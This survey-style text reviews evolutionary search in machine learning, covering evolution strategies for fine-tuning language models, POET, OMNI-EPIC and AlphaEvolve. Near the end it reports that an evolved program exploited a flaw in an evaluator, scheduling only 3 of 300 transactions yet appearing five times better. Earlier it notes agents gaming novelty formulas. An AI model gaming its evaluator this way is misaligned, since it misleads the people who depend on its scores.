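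With the same number of training evaluations, ES raised accuracy more on average than two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and gradient descent makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Across seven models, the average gain was 36.4 percentage points with ES, 17.9 with PPO and 21.4 with the better version of GRPO.

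Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, did not find this lead. They trained two models on four tasks, and GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight comparisons. Both studies tested the same two models on Countdown, with these accuracies:

| Model | Study | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
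| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The two studies differ mainly in their results for GRPO, which did far better when Abdi and colleagues ran it. They report peak accuracy during training, but they do so for both methods. The large ES lead in the first study is therefore probably due in large part to a weak GRPO baseline. ES was still competitive in a third comparison, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* by Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), which used a newer model with four billion weights. After 300 steps, ES was ahead of GRPO on all four tasks, with 78.6% against 74.5% on Countdown.

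### Why 30 copies can be enough

Earlier ES experiments had sometimes used populations of 10,000 or more for much smaller networks, so the success with 30 copies was a surprise. One explanation was that good models are easy to find near a pretrained one. *Neural Thickets* (2026) supports this with RandOpt, which randomly changes the weights of many copies of a model, keeps the best few copies and combines their answers by vote. RandOpt can match standard fine-tuning methods, and on some tasks most random changes to the weights improved accuracy. Random search is therefore a strong baseline for language models too.

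Evolution strategies (ES) can improve a parent network even when none of its perturbed copies performs better. Dailey and colleagues recorded runs in which all 30 copies were worse than their parent for long periods while the parent kept improving. Salimans and colleagues had thought it crucial that some copies do better.

An example with a single weight shows how this can happen. Suppose the weight w is 2.9 and the score is −(w − 3)², so the score is −0.01. Adding 1 to the weight lowers the score to −0.81, and subtracting 1 lowers it to −1.21. Both copies score much worse than the parent, but the difference between their scores, 0.4, divided by the gap of 2 between their weights, gives the correct derivative, 0.2. In a large network, all the random mutations have nearly the same length, so moving that far lowers every copy's score by about the same amount, and the remaining differences between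 scores reflect which directions are better.

Dailey and colleagues also tried noise small enough for some copies to beat the parent. Training became slower because random variation in the scores hid the useful differences. Following only the best of the 30 copies worked, but not as well as averaging them all.

Very small populations still fail, which *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes to information lost when scores are rescaled. ES for language models usually rescales the scores in each generation to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two copies, scores of 0.50 and 0.51 then become −1 and 1, just as scores of 0 and 1 would, so the size of the difference is lost.

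### Forgetting earlier abilities

The sideways movement in ES accumulates. When Abdi and colleagues used ES to train a model on Countdown, its accuracy on that task levelled off after about 200 steps. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, kept falling and dropped about 10% from its best. GRPO caused no such decline. After 500 steps, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

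Hoy and colleagues showed that a random walk explains nearly all of this distance. In theory, the total movement in directions that do not affect the task is α√(dT/n) after T steps of size α, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of copies. For their model, with four billion weights, 30 copies and α = 0.00075, the formula gives about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. They measured 87.28 and 173.00.

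Studies disagree on whether this movement causes forgetting. As Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in turn, its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. But its score on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points with ES and fell 1.3 with GRPO. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the larger weight changes, a small share of the total, produced the improvement on the task. Other abilities largely survived under suitable settings, and they blamed the losses in earlier work on overfitting to small training sets. Abdi and colleagues had used only 200 examples per task. Stopping early also helps. Hoy and colleagues saw clear losses on earlier tasks with 300 steps per task but not with 100.

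### Cheaper noise

Testing many copies of a large model is slow because each copy needs its own random noise for every weight. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced a faster method called EGGROLL. A layer whose weights form a 4,096 by 4,096 grid would normally need 16.8 million random numbers for each copy. EGGROLL draws one random column and one random row, 8,192 numbers in all, and multiplies them to fill the grid. The copies can then share the original model's weights, and each needs only a small correction. With large populations, this made training more than a hundred times faster.

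Each copy's noise is a very restricted pattern, but the average of many such patterns is not. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that the restriction adds only 0.098% to the estimate's random error for a grid of this size. They also constructed an artificial score for which EGGROLL moves away from the best solution, though ordinary noise would not.

EGGROLL let Sarkar and colleagues use populations of more than a million on a single graphics processor. They trained a small language model from scratch with whole-number weights, which are poorly suited to gradient descent. Its error in predicting text was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a conventional model trained by plain gradient descent on the same amount of data per step. But training it took about 180 times as much computing time, so evolution is still a very inefficient way to train a language model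 from scratch.

Fine-tuning was more practical. When used to fine-tune an RWKV-7 model on Countdown with the same hardware and time, EGGROLL reached 35% and GRPO 23%. However, RWKV-7 is unusually well suited to running many copies at once, and the two methods did about equally well on the more common Transformer models.

Kaya and Hashemi made EGGROLL faster by dropping the mirrored copies and comparing each copy with the average of the others. In about 29 hours, a model with 14 billion weights completed 523 steps instead of 200, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, was 52.8% instead of 44.7%. When they used the saved computation for more copies per step rather than more steps, accuracy hardly changed, even though the error of each estimate fell by about half.

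### When to use evolution instead of reinforcement learning

The theoretical case for ES is strongest when a task takes many steps and the reward comes late. Reinforcement learning usually explores by adding randomness to each action, so the noise in its gradient estimate grows with the number of actions. ES adds randomness once, to the weights, so the noise in its estimate does not depend on the length of the task. Salimans and colleagues tested this on Pong by changing how often the network chose an action, and ES learned about equally fast each time. This advantage does not help if no copy of the network ever earns a reward. ES scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do a lot before scoring.

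A more practical reason to use ES is that it needs less memory. Backpropagation has to store intermediate results, and its optimisers keep extra numbers for every weight, while ES only runs the model. Sarkar and colleagues used ES to fine-tune a model with 14 billion weights on hardware that had too little memory for GRPO. ES can still take many hours of computing, so it is most attractive when memory is scarce or many processors are available.

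ES also seems to preserve more ways of solving a problem. Suppose one model always solves 60% of the questions and never solves the rest, while another has an even chance on 90% of them. With one attempt per question, the first solves more, 60% against 45%, but with 16 attempts the second solves nearly 90%. Ba and colleagues similarly found that GRPO improved single attempts more on average, but ES did better with 16 or 32 attempts. After training on school mathematics, GRPO did worse than the untrained model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports the same advantage for ES on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. ES is therefore a good choice when a program can check many answers and keep a correct one, as it can with code or formal proofs.

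## Systems that also invent their own problems, 2017 to 2025

In nearly all the experiments described so far, a person chose the problem, and it stayed the same throughout the run. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) argued in *Open-endedness* that this limits even novelty search, because a maze has only so many places to stop and a robot has only so many interesting ways to walk. They expected such searches to run out of interesting results within days, after which a search could go on producing slightly different jittery movements almost forever, but nothing anyone would want.

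In nature, solutions also create new problems. Trees were one way of surviving, and their leaves made the giraffe's way possible. Stanley and his co-authors concluded that the most powerful kind of search would have to generate new problems as well as new solutions.

Evolving opponents create new problems for each other, but in the robot duel of 2004 every problem was still a duel in the same room. In 2017, Jonathan Brant and Stanley went further with minimal criterion coevolution, which evolves mazes alongside the networks that solve them. A network can reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze can reproduce if at least one network solves it. The mazes grew more complex, but nothing rewarded a network for improving on a maze it had already solved. The method also discarded any maze that no current network could solve, even if a network could have learned to solve it with a little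 training.

### Defining open-endedness

Stanley and his co-authors took evolution on Earth as their model of open-endedness, because it is a single process that has kept producing new and more complex things for billions of years. Open-endedness is hard to measure. Mark Bedau proposed a set of statistics for it in 1992, and a simulated world called Geb passed the strictest level of the test. But people watching such worlds saw creatures learning to chase each other and little else of interest. That judgement may be partly subjective, because what counts as an innovation depends on the environment and on what someone wants to do there. Gears on a bicycle, for example, are an innovation only if there are hills that somebody wants to climb.

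Lisa Soros and Stanley had instead looked for conditions that any open-ended evolutionary system must meet. In 2014 they proposed four:

- Individuals must meet some nontrivial minimum standard before they can reproduce.
- New individuals must create new ways of meeting that standard.
- Individuals must decide for themselves how and where to interact with the world.
- Their size and complexity must have no built-in limit.

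*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) dealt with the subjectivity by including an observer in the definition. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as animals, programs or scientific papers. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, artifact T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is its expected value. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

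Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

However much of the series the observer has seen, artifacts that are harder to predict always lie further ahead. Seeing more of the series always makes any given future artifact easier to predict.

Suppose each artifact is a copy of the last one with one unpredictable part added, and the loss counts the parts the observer gets wrong. The expected loss is then T − t.

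| Artifacts seen | Loss for artifact 4 | Loss for artifact 5 | Loss for artifact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The losses rise along each row, which is novelty, and fall down each column, which is learnability.

White noise on a television screen fails the test because frame 1,000 is no harder to predict than frame 10. An observer can learn how often each shade appears, but the losses do not rise along a row. If someone keeps switching the television to a new, randomly chosen kind of noise, each channel may be a surprise, but seeing the earlier channels does not help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

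A game-playing program can count as open-ended for a while. During training, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo produced a series of versions that played moves human experts did not expect, and people could improve their results against it by studying its play. Once training ends, no new versions appear. Whether a program counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues point out that an observer who already knew the perfect strategy would never find a new version novel, while an average player might find the later versions too strange to learn from.

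Biological evolution fits the definition much better. An observer who had seen only single cells would find a fish hard to predict and a bird harder still, but knowing the earlier species would help because later ones inherit most of their features. No finite record can prove that this will continue forever, so Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended only up to a time limit. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks in simulated 3D worlds, whose new abilities began to level off after about a month of training.

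They argued that, by this definition, a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can model that dataset. They allowed that this could change if the model were retrained on new data, or if it combined ideas and some outside check tested whether the results were valid.

The definition makes novelty and learnability precise, but it does not specify what is interesting. As the example in the table shows, an endlessly growing list meets both conditions if its unpredictable part is a random digit added at each step, but hardly anyone would call it inventive. Hughes and colleagues leave the question of interest to the observer, whose loss determines which features are worth predicting. An observer who does not care about the digits will find nothing new in the list.

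### POET

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) at Uber built a system that invents obstacle courses and trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them in a two-dimensional world. A few numbers describe each course: the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of the ground. Each course has its own agent, a small neural network that controls the walker. The agent scores points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or using a lot of force, and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when the agent reaches the end with at least 230 points.

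POET starts with flat ground and one untrained agent, then repeats four steps, though it does not create courses or attempt transfers in every round:

1. Copy courses whose agents score at least 200, and mutate the copies, for example by widening the gaps.
2. Discard new courses that are too easy or too hard, and give priority to those least like earlier ones.
3. Train every agent on its own course with one step of an evolution strategy, using 512 noisy copies of the network.
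4. Try the agents on each other's courses. If a visiting agent does better than the resident, a copy of it takes over the course.

The filter in step 2 keeps a course only if an agent's initial score on it is between 50 and 300. If the scores are 312 on slightly rough ground, 160 on narrow gaps and −60 on a mixture of gaps and stumps, POET keeps only the course with narrow gaps. Unlike minimal criterion coevolution, POET can keep a course that no agent has solved yet, as long as one makes some progress on it. In the experiments, POET kept up to 20 courses active and removed the oldest to make room.

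Wang and colleagues describe one case where transfer helped in both directions. An agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the upright agent back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching one. After the same amount of training, the upright agent scored 349 and the crouching agent 309. With transfer turned off, the crouching agent never stood up in 3,000 further rounds, because flat ground didn't require it to.

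Wang and colleagues tested whether the hard courses needed this roundabout route by training new agents directly on five courses that POET had created and solved. They used the same evolution strategy and made five attempts per course. In the comparisons on gaps, rough ground and stumps, each attempt had up to 16,000 steps.

| Course | Best score from direct training | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
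| Wide gaps | 17.9 | 230 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 | 230 |
| High stumps | 13.6 | 230 |
| Very large downward steps | 24.0 | 230 |
| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 | 230 |

The directly trained agents typically walked up to a difficult obstacle and stopped. Standing still avoids the 100-point penalty for falling, so it is a local optimum. This result is strong evidence that direct training with this method and this score fails on these courses. It does not show that POET is better at solving a course chosen in advance, because the researchers picked the courses after POET had solved them. They say that POET cannot guarantee reaching a particular target.

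In a tougher comparison, new agents trained on a series of courses that became steadily more like the target. This worked fairly well for the easiest of three difficulty levels but fell short on the other two. Each attempt had as many training steps as POET had used along the line of courses and transfers leading to its solution. That count excludes POET's training on branches that did not lead to the solution, which a real run also requires.

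The clearest test of transfer was to turn it off and change nothing else. Three runs without transfer solved no courses at the highest difficulty level, where the gaps were at least twice as wide as in a standard hard version of the task and the ground was at least 4.5 times as rough. The three full runs did solve such courses. Each made roughly 19,000 attempts to replace a course's agent with one from another course, and about half succeeded. Nobody could have planned most of these replacements, which supports Stanley and Lehman's argument that useful stepping stones are hard to recognise beforehand.

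POET could still only make harder versions of the same few obstacles, each up to a maximum size, for a robot whose body never changed. It could not invent a new kind of obstacle, such as a door or a swimming pool. A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), describes the original as still struggling to balance creativity with optimisation.

### AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, one of POET's developers, made this kind of system part of a plan for producing general AI, meaning AI roughly as capable as a person. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, contrasts two approaches. In the manual approach, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one, and then somebody has to fit dozens or hundreds of them together. An AI-generating algorithm would instead learn as much of the design as possible. Clune divides the work into three parts, or pillars:

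- learning the architecture of the neural network
- learning the learning algorithm itself
- generating the environments in which the system learns

Methods such as CoDeepNEAT and AmoebaNet belong to the first pillar. Clune considered the third the hardest and least studied, and described POET as a first step towards it.

One of Clune's arguments is that learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning. In computer vision, researchers first programmed whole systems by hand, then designed features and let a program learn how to use them, and from about 2012 let networks learn the features too. His other argument is that the approach has already worked once, since evolution produced the human mind. But evolution needed a planet and billions of years, and no one knows how much of that computation an algorithm could avoid.

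Clune also argues that the environment generator should not aim directly for intelligence, just as an IQ test can't help choose between bacteria, because all of them score zero. For ambitious goals, Clune prefers an open-ended generator that keeps adding different environments, in the hope that general intelligence will eventually emerge in one of them. This requires a way of describing environments that can represent every possible one, a property Clune calls Darwin Complete. POET described its environments with a short list of obstacle sizes, which could represent only a tiny fraction of them.

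Clune thought this path more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, though he stressed the uncertainty. Hughes and colleagues note that recent advances have relied chiefly on training large models on data from the internet, an approach that fits neither path well. Those models started from a vast record of human discoveries, so they did not have to repeat the whole process of evolution. They also offered a new way to build the third pillar.

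### OMNI: asking a language model what is interesting

Filtering out tasks that are too easy or too hard still leaves far too many. An agent that has learned to collect one piece of wood can go on to collect two, three and four, and each of these tasks is learnable and slightly new. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) proposed asking a language model which tasks people would find interesting. Agents had often exploited earlier formulas for novelty or curiosity, for example by producing many trivial results that differed only superficially.

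OMNI first measures learning progress, which is how much the agent's success rate on each task has changed recently. Tasks with more progress get a larger weight and come up more often in training. A language model is then told what the agent can already do and labels the other tasks as interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001, so the agent practises it far less often.

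Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, had 1,364 tasks. In AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen, the language model GPT-4 also invented the tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The numbers below are the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

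| World | Tasks chosen at random | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A task counted as learned at a 20% success rate in the first two worlds and a 60% success rate in the kitchen. In Crafter, OMNI learned more tasks in total than the version that trained on the boring ones, probably because skills from the interesting tasks carried over.

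The kitchen result is less informative about interest, because GPT-4's advantage there may have come largely from suggesting tasks a beginner could do. The other two methods received randomly assembled tasks, most of which were too hard.

### OMNI-EPIC: writing the environments too

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea by having language models write the environments as code. A model is shown similar tasks from an archive, including failures, and describes a new one. A model then writes a Python program that builds the simulated world, rewards the agent and determines when the attempt ends. If the program does not run, the model gets up to five tries at fixing it. Another check compares the finished task with the most similar tasks in the archive and rejects it if it is not interesting enough.

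An agent that has already learned something similar then trains on the task. Separate code, also written by a language model, checks whether the agent succeeds. If the agent fails, the model can make the task easier. If the agent keeps failing, the task enters the archive as a failure.

In one run of OMNI-EPIC, agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross that too. After an agent failed to push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks had no box. Over the whole run, agents learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the interest check rejected one.

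A longer run of 200 rounds produced much more varied tasks, from kicking balls at moving targets to fetching objects from other rooms, although none of the three starting tasks contained moving objects. But this run skipped training and assumed that agents would solve every task, so it is evidence only that the system can keep proposing different tasks, not that agents could learn them.

Faldor and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Without the archive, or without the requests and checks for interest, the tasks were significantly less varied, as measured from their text and code. The full system also had a higher count of tasks that were new, solvable and interesting, and this count was still rising when the runs ended. However, a language model decided which tasks were interesting, so the count favours a system that uses a language model to choose interesting tasks. In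 a study with 50 people, their judgements matched the system's check for success 72.7% of the time, so some tasks recorded as learned may not have been.

### Can a model judge what is interesting?

In Crafter and BabyAI, OMNI learned nearly as much as a version with an ideal judge that the researchers had built. But most of the boring tasks were obvious, such as collecting nine pieces of wood instead of eight, and the joined or reworded tasks used in further tests are also fairly easy to spot. These results show that a language model can filter out trivial repetition, something earlier formulas did badly.

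Direct comparisons with people are less reassuring. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) found that language models' ratings of mathematics problems captured some of what people found interesting, but generally not the spread of opinion among them. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) reports that people and GPT-4o generally agreed about which images were interesting, but nearly all their agreement was on images that both called interesting. Two judges who each said yes to a random 95% of images would agree about 90% of the time, so this kind of agreement is weak evidence that a model can tell good ideas from dull ones.

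Relying on a single model's opinion may matter more than the model's average error. Picbreeder's skull depended on different visitors liking different pictures. If one model makes every choice, nobody else can keep a stepping stone that it rates as uninteresting. A model trained on human writing may also undervalue ideas unlike anything people have written about. Faldor and colleagues hope that a growing archive of discoveries will lead the model beyond its training data. They could not find the generated environments online, but they leave open whether the model can go beyond that data.

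Zhang and colleagues expect any model of what is interesting to develop faults once a system optimises against it. A task generator trained to score well with this model might learn to produce tasks that only sound interesting. The researchers suggest updating the model with new human ratings during the search. OMNI and OMNI-EPIC reduce the risk by not training the generator this way, and by testing whether agents can learn the tasks. A language model's judgement is useful for removing obvious repetition, but nobody has shown that it can guide a very long search by itself.

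### Two uses of "open-ended"

Stanley, Hughes and their colleagues use "open-ended" to describe unlimited invention. Researchers also use the term for a search that keeps an archive of varied candidates and can build on any of them, even when the only goal is to raise a fixed score.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use "open-ended" in two senses. They define open-endedness as continual invention without a fixed objective, but their self-modifying agents work towards scores on fixed sets of tasks. They use "open-ended exploration" to mean keeping an archive of agents and branching from many of its members. They say that their results do not establish unlimited improvement.

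*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a 100-step search for better optimisation software as open-ended. One agent edits the software, and another edits the instructions of both agents. At the end, the system returns the version that scores best on a set of test problems. Because the scores are scaled so that 1 is perfect, the search cannot measure any improvement beyond that point.

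An archive is useful even when the goal never changes, but higher scores on a fixed test are not evidence that a system can keep inventing. POET and OMNI-EPIC come closer to continual invention because they create new tasks, though POET is limited to a few kinds of obstacle and OMNI-EPIC to a single simulator.

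## Language models as the source of mutations, 2022 to 2026

OMNI-EPIC used language models to write new tasks as code. Researchers had already used such models in evolutionary search to mutate programs without breaking them.

Genetic programming had always struggled to produce useful mutations, because even a small random edit can stop a program from running or make it do something different. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) points out that mutating code one character at a time also allows too many options. If each character can become any of 94 others, a function of 200 characters has 18,800 possible single changes and about 176 million possible pairs of changes, nearly all of them useless. Researchers therefore chose a short list of functions and variables for evolution to combine. This made useful mutations more likely, but choosing the list took expertise for each new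 problem and limited what could evolve.

Random mutation is especially bad at making several changes that only work together. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, measured this with a function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by 2. They introduced up to five bugs, first misnaming the four variables one by one and then changing the 2 to a 3. Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially with each extra bug, and it never fixed all five in 100,000 tries. A language model with 300 million weights fixed all five in a single edit. It had probably seen similar functions during training, so the test was fairly easy for it.

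### Evolution through Large Models

In Evolution through Large Models (ELM), Lehman and colleagues mutated programs with a diff model, a language model trained on code changes from GitHub. Each change came with a short message describing its purpose. Given a file and a message, the model predicts which lines to remove and add. To mutate a candidate, ELM gives the model the candidate's code and a vague message, such as "Small change to make_walker function".

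The main experiment evolved two-dimensional walking robots made of masses and springs. Each genome was a Python program that built a robot, and its score was how far the robot travelled on flat ground. MAP-Elites stored the best robot for each combination of height, width and mass in a grid of 1,728 cells. Each run started from one crude, hand-written program and tested about a million edits. Runs from nearly all the starting programs filled most of the grid. Runs that began with a simple square were slower to find heavy robots, because the program first had to gain loops or reusable functions that could join many squares.

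Lehman and colleagues then trained the diff model further on edits that MAP-Elites had accepted. The retrained model wrote more edits that produced runnable programs, and the search found better and more varied robots. Another round of training brought smaller gains. The original model had never seen programs for these robots, so it could not have been copying finished designs.

Later work showed that the method does not need a model trained on code changes. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) prompts a model with several parent programs, and the model continues the pattern with a new one. On the same robot task, about 30% of the programs from a model with six billion weights produced valid robots.

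### The loop in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind applied the idea to mathematics and algorithms with FunSearch in 2023, and then with a more general system that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, described. Both keep a database of programs and ask a language model to improve on them. In AlphaEvolve, the loop works like this:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores.
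2. The search program draws a parent and several other programs from the database.
3. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background information about the problem.
4. A language model replies with edits. Each edit gives some existing lines and the lines that should replace them.
5. The search program applies the edits, and the evaluator runs the result on increasingly difficult tests, stopping early if it does badly.
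6. The new program enters the database with its scores, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

Selection happens in step 2, where better programs are more likely to become parents. To keep some variety, the database combines ideas from MAP-Elites with islands, which are separate populations that evolve mostly on their own.

In a small example, the task is to fit two circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The parent program puts them side by side. Each group of three numbers gives a circle's horizontal position, vertical position and radius.

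```
def pack():
    r = 0.25
    return [(0.25, 0.5, r), (0.75, 0.5, r)]
```

The evaluator checks that the circles stay inside the square without overlapping, and returns 0.5. The language model then proposes replacing the last two lines with these:

```
    r = 1 / (2 + 2 ** 0.5)
    return [(r, r, r), (1 - r, 1 - r, r)]
```

The circles now sit in opposite corners, and the score rises to 0.586, the highest possible for two circles. The edit had to change both the radius and the positions, because a larger radius alone would make the circles overlap and extend outside the square, and new positions alone would keep the score at 0.5.

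AlphaEvolve differs from FunSearch mainly in scale, as Novikov and colleagues describe:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one Python function of up to 20 lines | whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to test a candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors |
| Replies needed from the language model | millions | thousands |
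| Language models | small, with no benefit from larger ones | large, with better results from better models |

### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a procedure that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. Applying the procedure repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix increases the saving. For 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, five rounds would save about 10% of the multiplications.

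AlphaEvolve found this procedure indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such procedures. It started from a standard gradient-based method and improved it through 15 mutations. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, one more than the previous record.

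Other results went into use at Google. One was a short formula for deciding which machine in a data centre should run a new job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processing power that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. A job that would use half of both scores −3. If it would use half the processing power but only an eighth of the memory, it scores −4.875. The formula therefore penalizes placements that would use up one resource while leaving much of the other idle. It outperformed the existing rule on recent workloads not used in the search, and after Google adopted it, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

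AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models it runs on. Training involves multiplying huge matrices, which a program called a kernel splits into smaller blocks. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the block sizes, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These numbers imply that the kernel had accounted for about a twentieth of the training time. The work took days instead of months. AlphaEvolve could change only the block sizes, not the arithmetic, so a bad rule could slow the kernel but not make its answers wrong.

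Google has since reported many more uses. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants, quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs, and help solving several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Google's engineers also regularly use AlphaEvolve to help design the company's next AI chips. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports results from customers. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after testing nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks. The retailer Coolblue improved its sales forecasts by more than 5% after 200 iterations. Both announcements present only successes, so they don't show how often such searches fail.

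People still do a lot of the work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding hidden constraints in their problems and adjusting the scoring until the search produced valid solutions.

### Needing fewer candidates

Testing thousands of programs can be expensive, so several later systems were designed to test fewer. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), an open-source system from Sakana AI, balances picking the best parent programs with exploring others, rejects new programs too similar to old ones before testing them, and learns during the run which of several language models to use. It packed 26 circles into a square slightly better than AlphaEvolve had, in a run of only 150 generations that cost about $12.

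Some of that efficiency came from the prompt. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* that ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for this problem includes expert hints, such as placing circles at the corners and using a particular optimisation library. The system reached its published result in all three runs with these hints, but in one of three with a plainer prompt.

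*ASI-Evolve* (2026) gives its search a "cognition base" of structured prior knowledge and a separate analyser that studies experimental results. This helps the search make progress quickly at the start. The paper applies the system to improving AI models, including one that predicts how drugs interact with their targets. For both ASI-Evolve and ShinkaEvolve, the number of candidates tested understates the total effort because it leaves out the work that produced the knowledge they use.

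The results of comparisons also depend on who runs them and which problems they use. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduced another open-source system. With matched budgets, it beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, on six of nine problems.

### Evolution against repeated sampling

A language model can also solve many of these problems without evolution if it writes enough separate programs and the evaluator picks the best. Novikov and colleagues tested how much evolution contributed by giving the model the same initial program every time instead of building on its improvements. With the same amount of computation, the version without evolution did significantly worse on matrix multiplication and on the problem of touching spheres.

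Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, giving each method a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling, in which the model never sees its earlier programs, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other method, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so small differences mean little, but its more complex search gave no clear advantage.

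How a person set up the problem mattered more. On one problem, where lower is better, every method improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large.

Comparing methods by the number of programs they generate can also make evolution look better than it is. Evolutionary prompts include earlier programs, so each new candidate uses more tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (October 2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues found that each evolutionary candidate used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample. They compared three evolutionary systems with independent sampling on five tasks, giving both sides the same number of tokens.

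| Task | Cost of an evolved candidate, in independent samples | Evolution's advantage at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 6.0 | 23% to 28% |
| Sending data between cloud regions | 5.8 | −1% to 5% |
| Packing circles | 4.6 | 1% to 4% |
| Scheduling transactions | 7.2 | 2% to 4% |
| Scheduling work for language models | 4.8 | 0% |

The figures for scheduling transactions exclude programs that exploited a flaw in the evaluator. Before this correction, one evolutionary system appeared five times as good as sampling, because its best program scheduled only three of the 300 transactions. The comparison may understate evolution's advantage over longer runs, since evolution was still improving when the runs ended, while independent sampling had nearly stopped improving.

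The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think evolution helps here because a good arrangement can keep improving through a long series of edits. The results of Gideoni and colleagues fit this explanation. On their version of the problem, the method that showed the model earlier programs scored 9% higher than independent sampling. On the other tasks in the table, independent sampling usually did almost as well.

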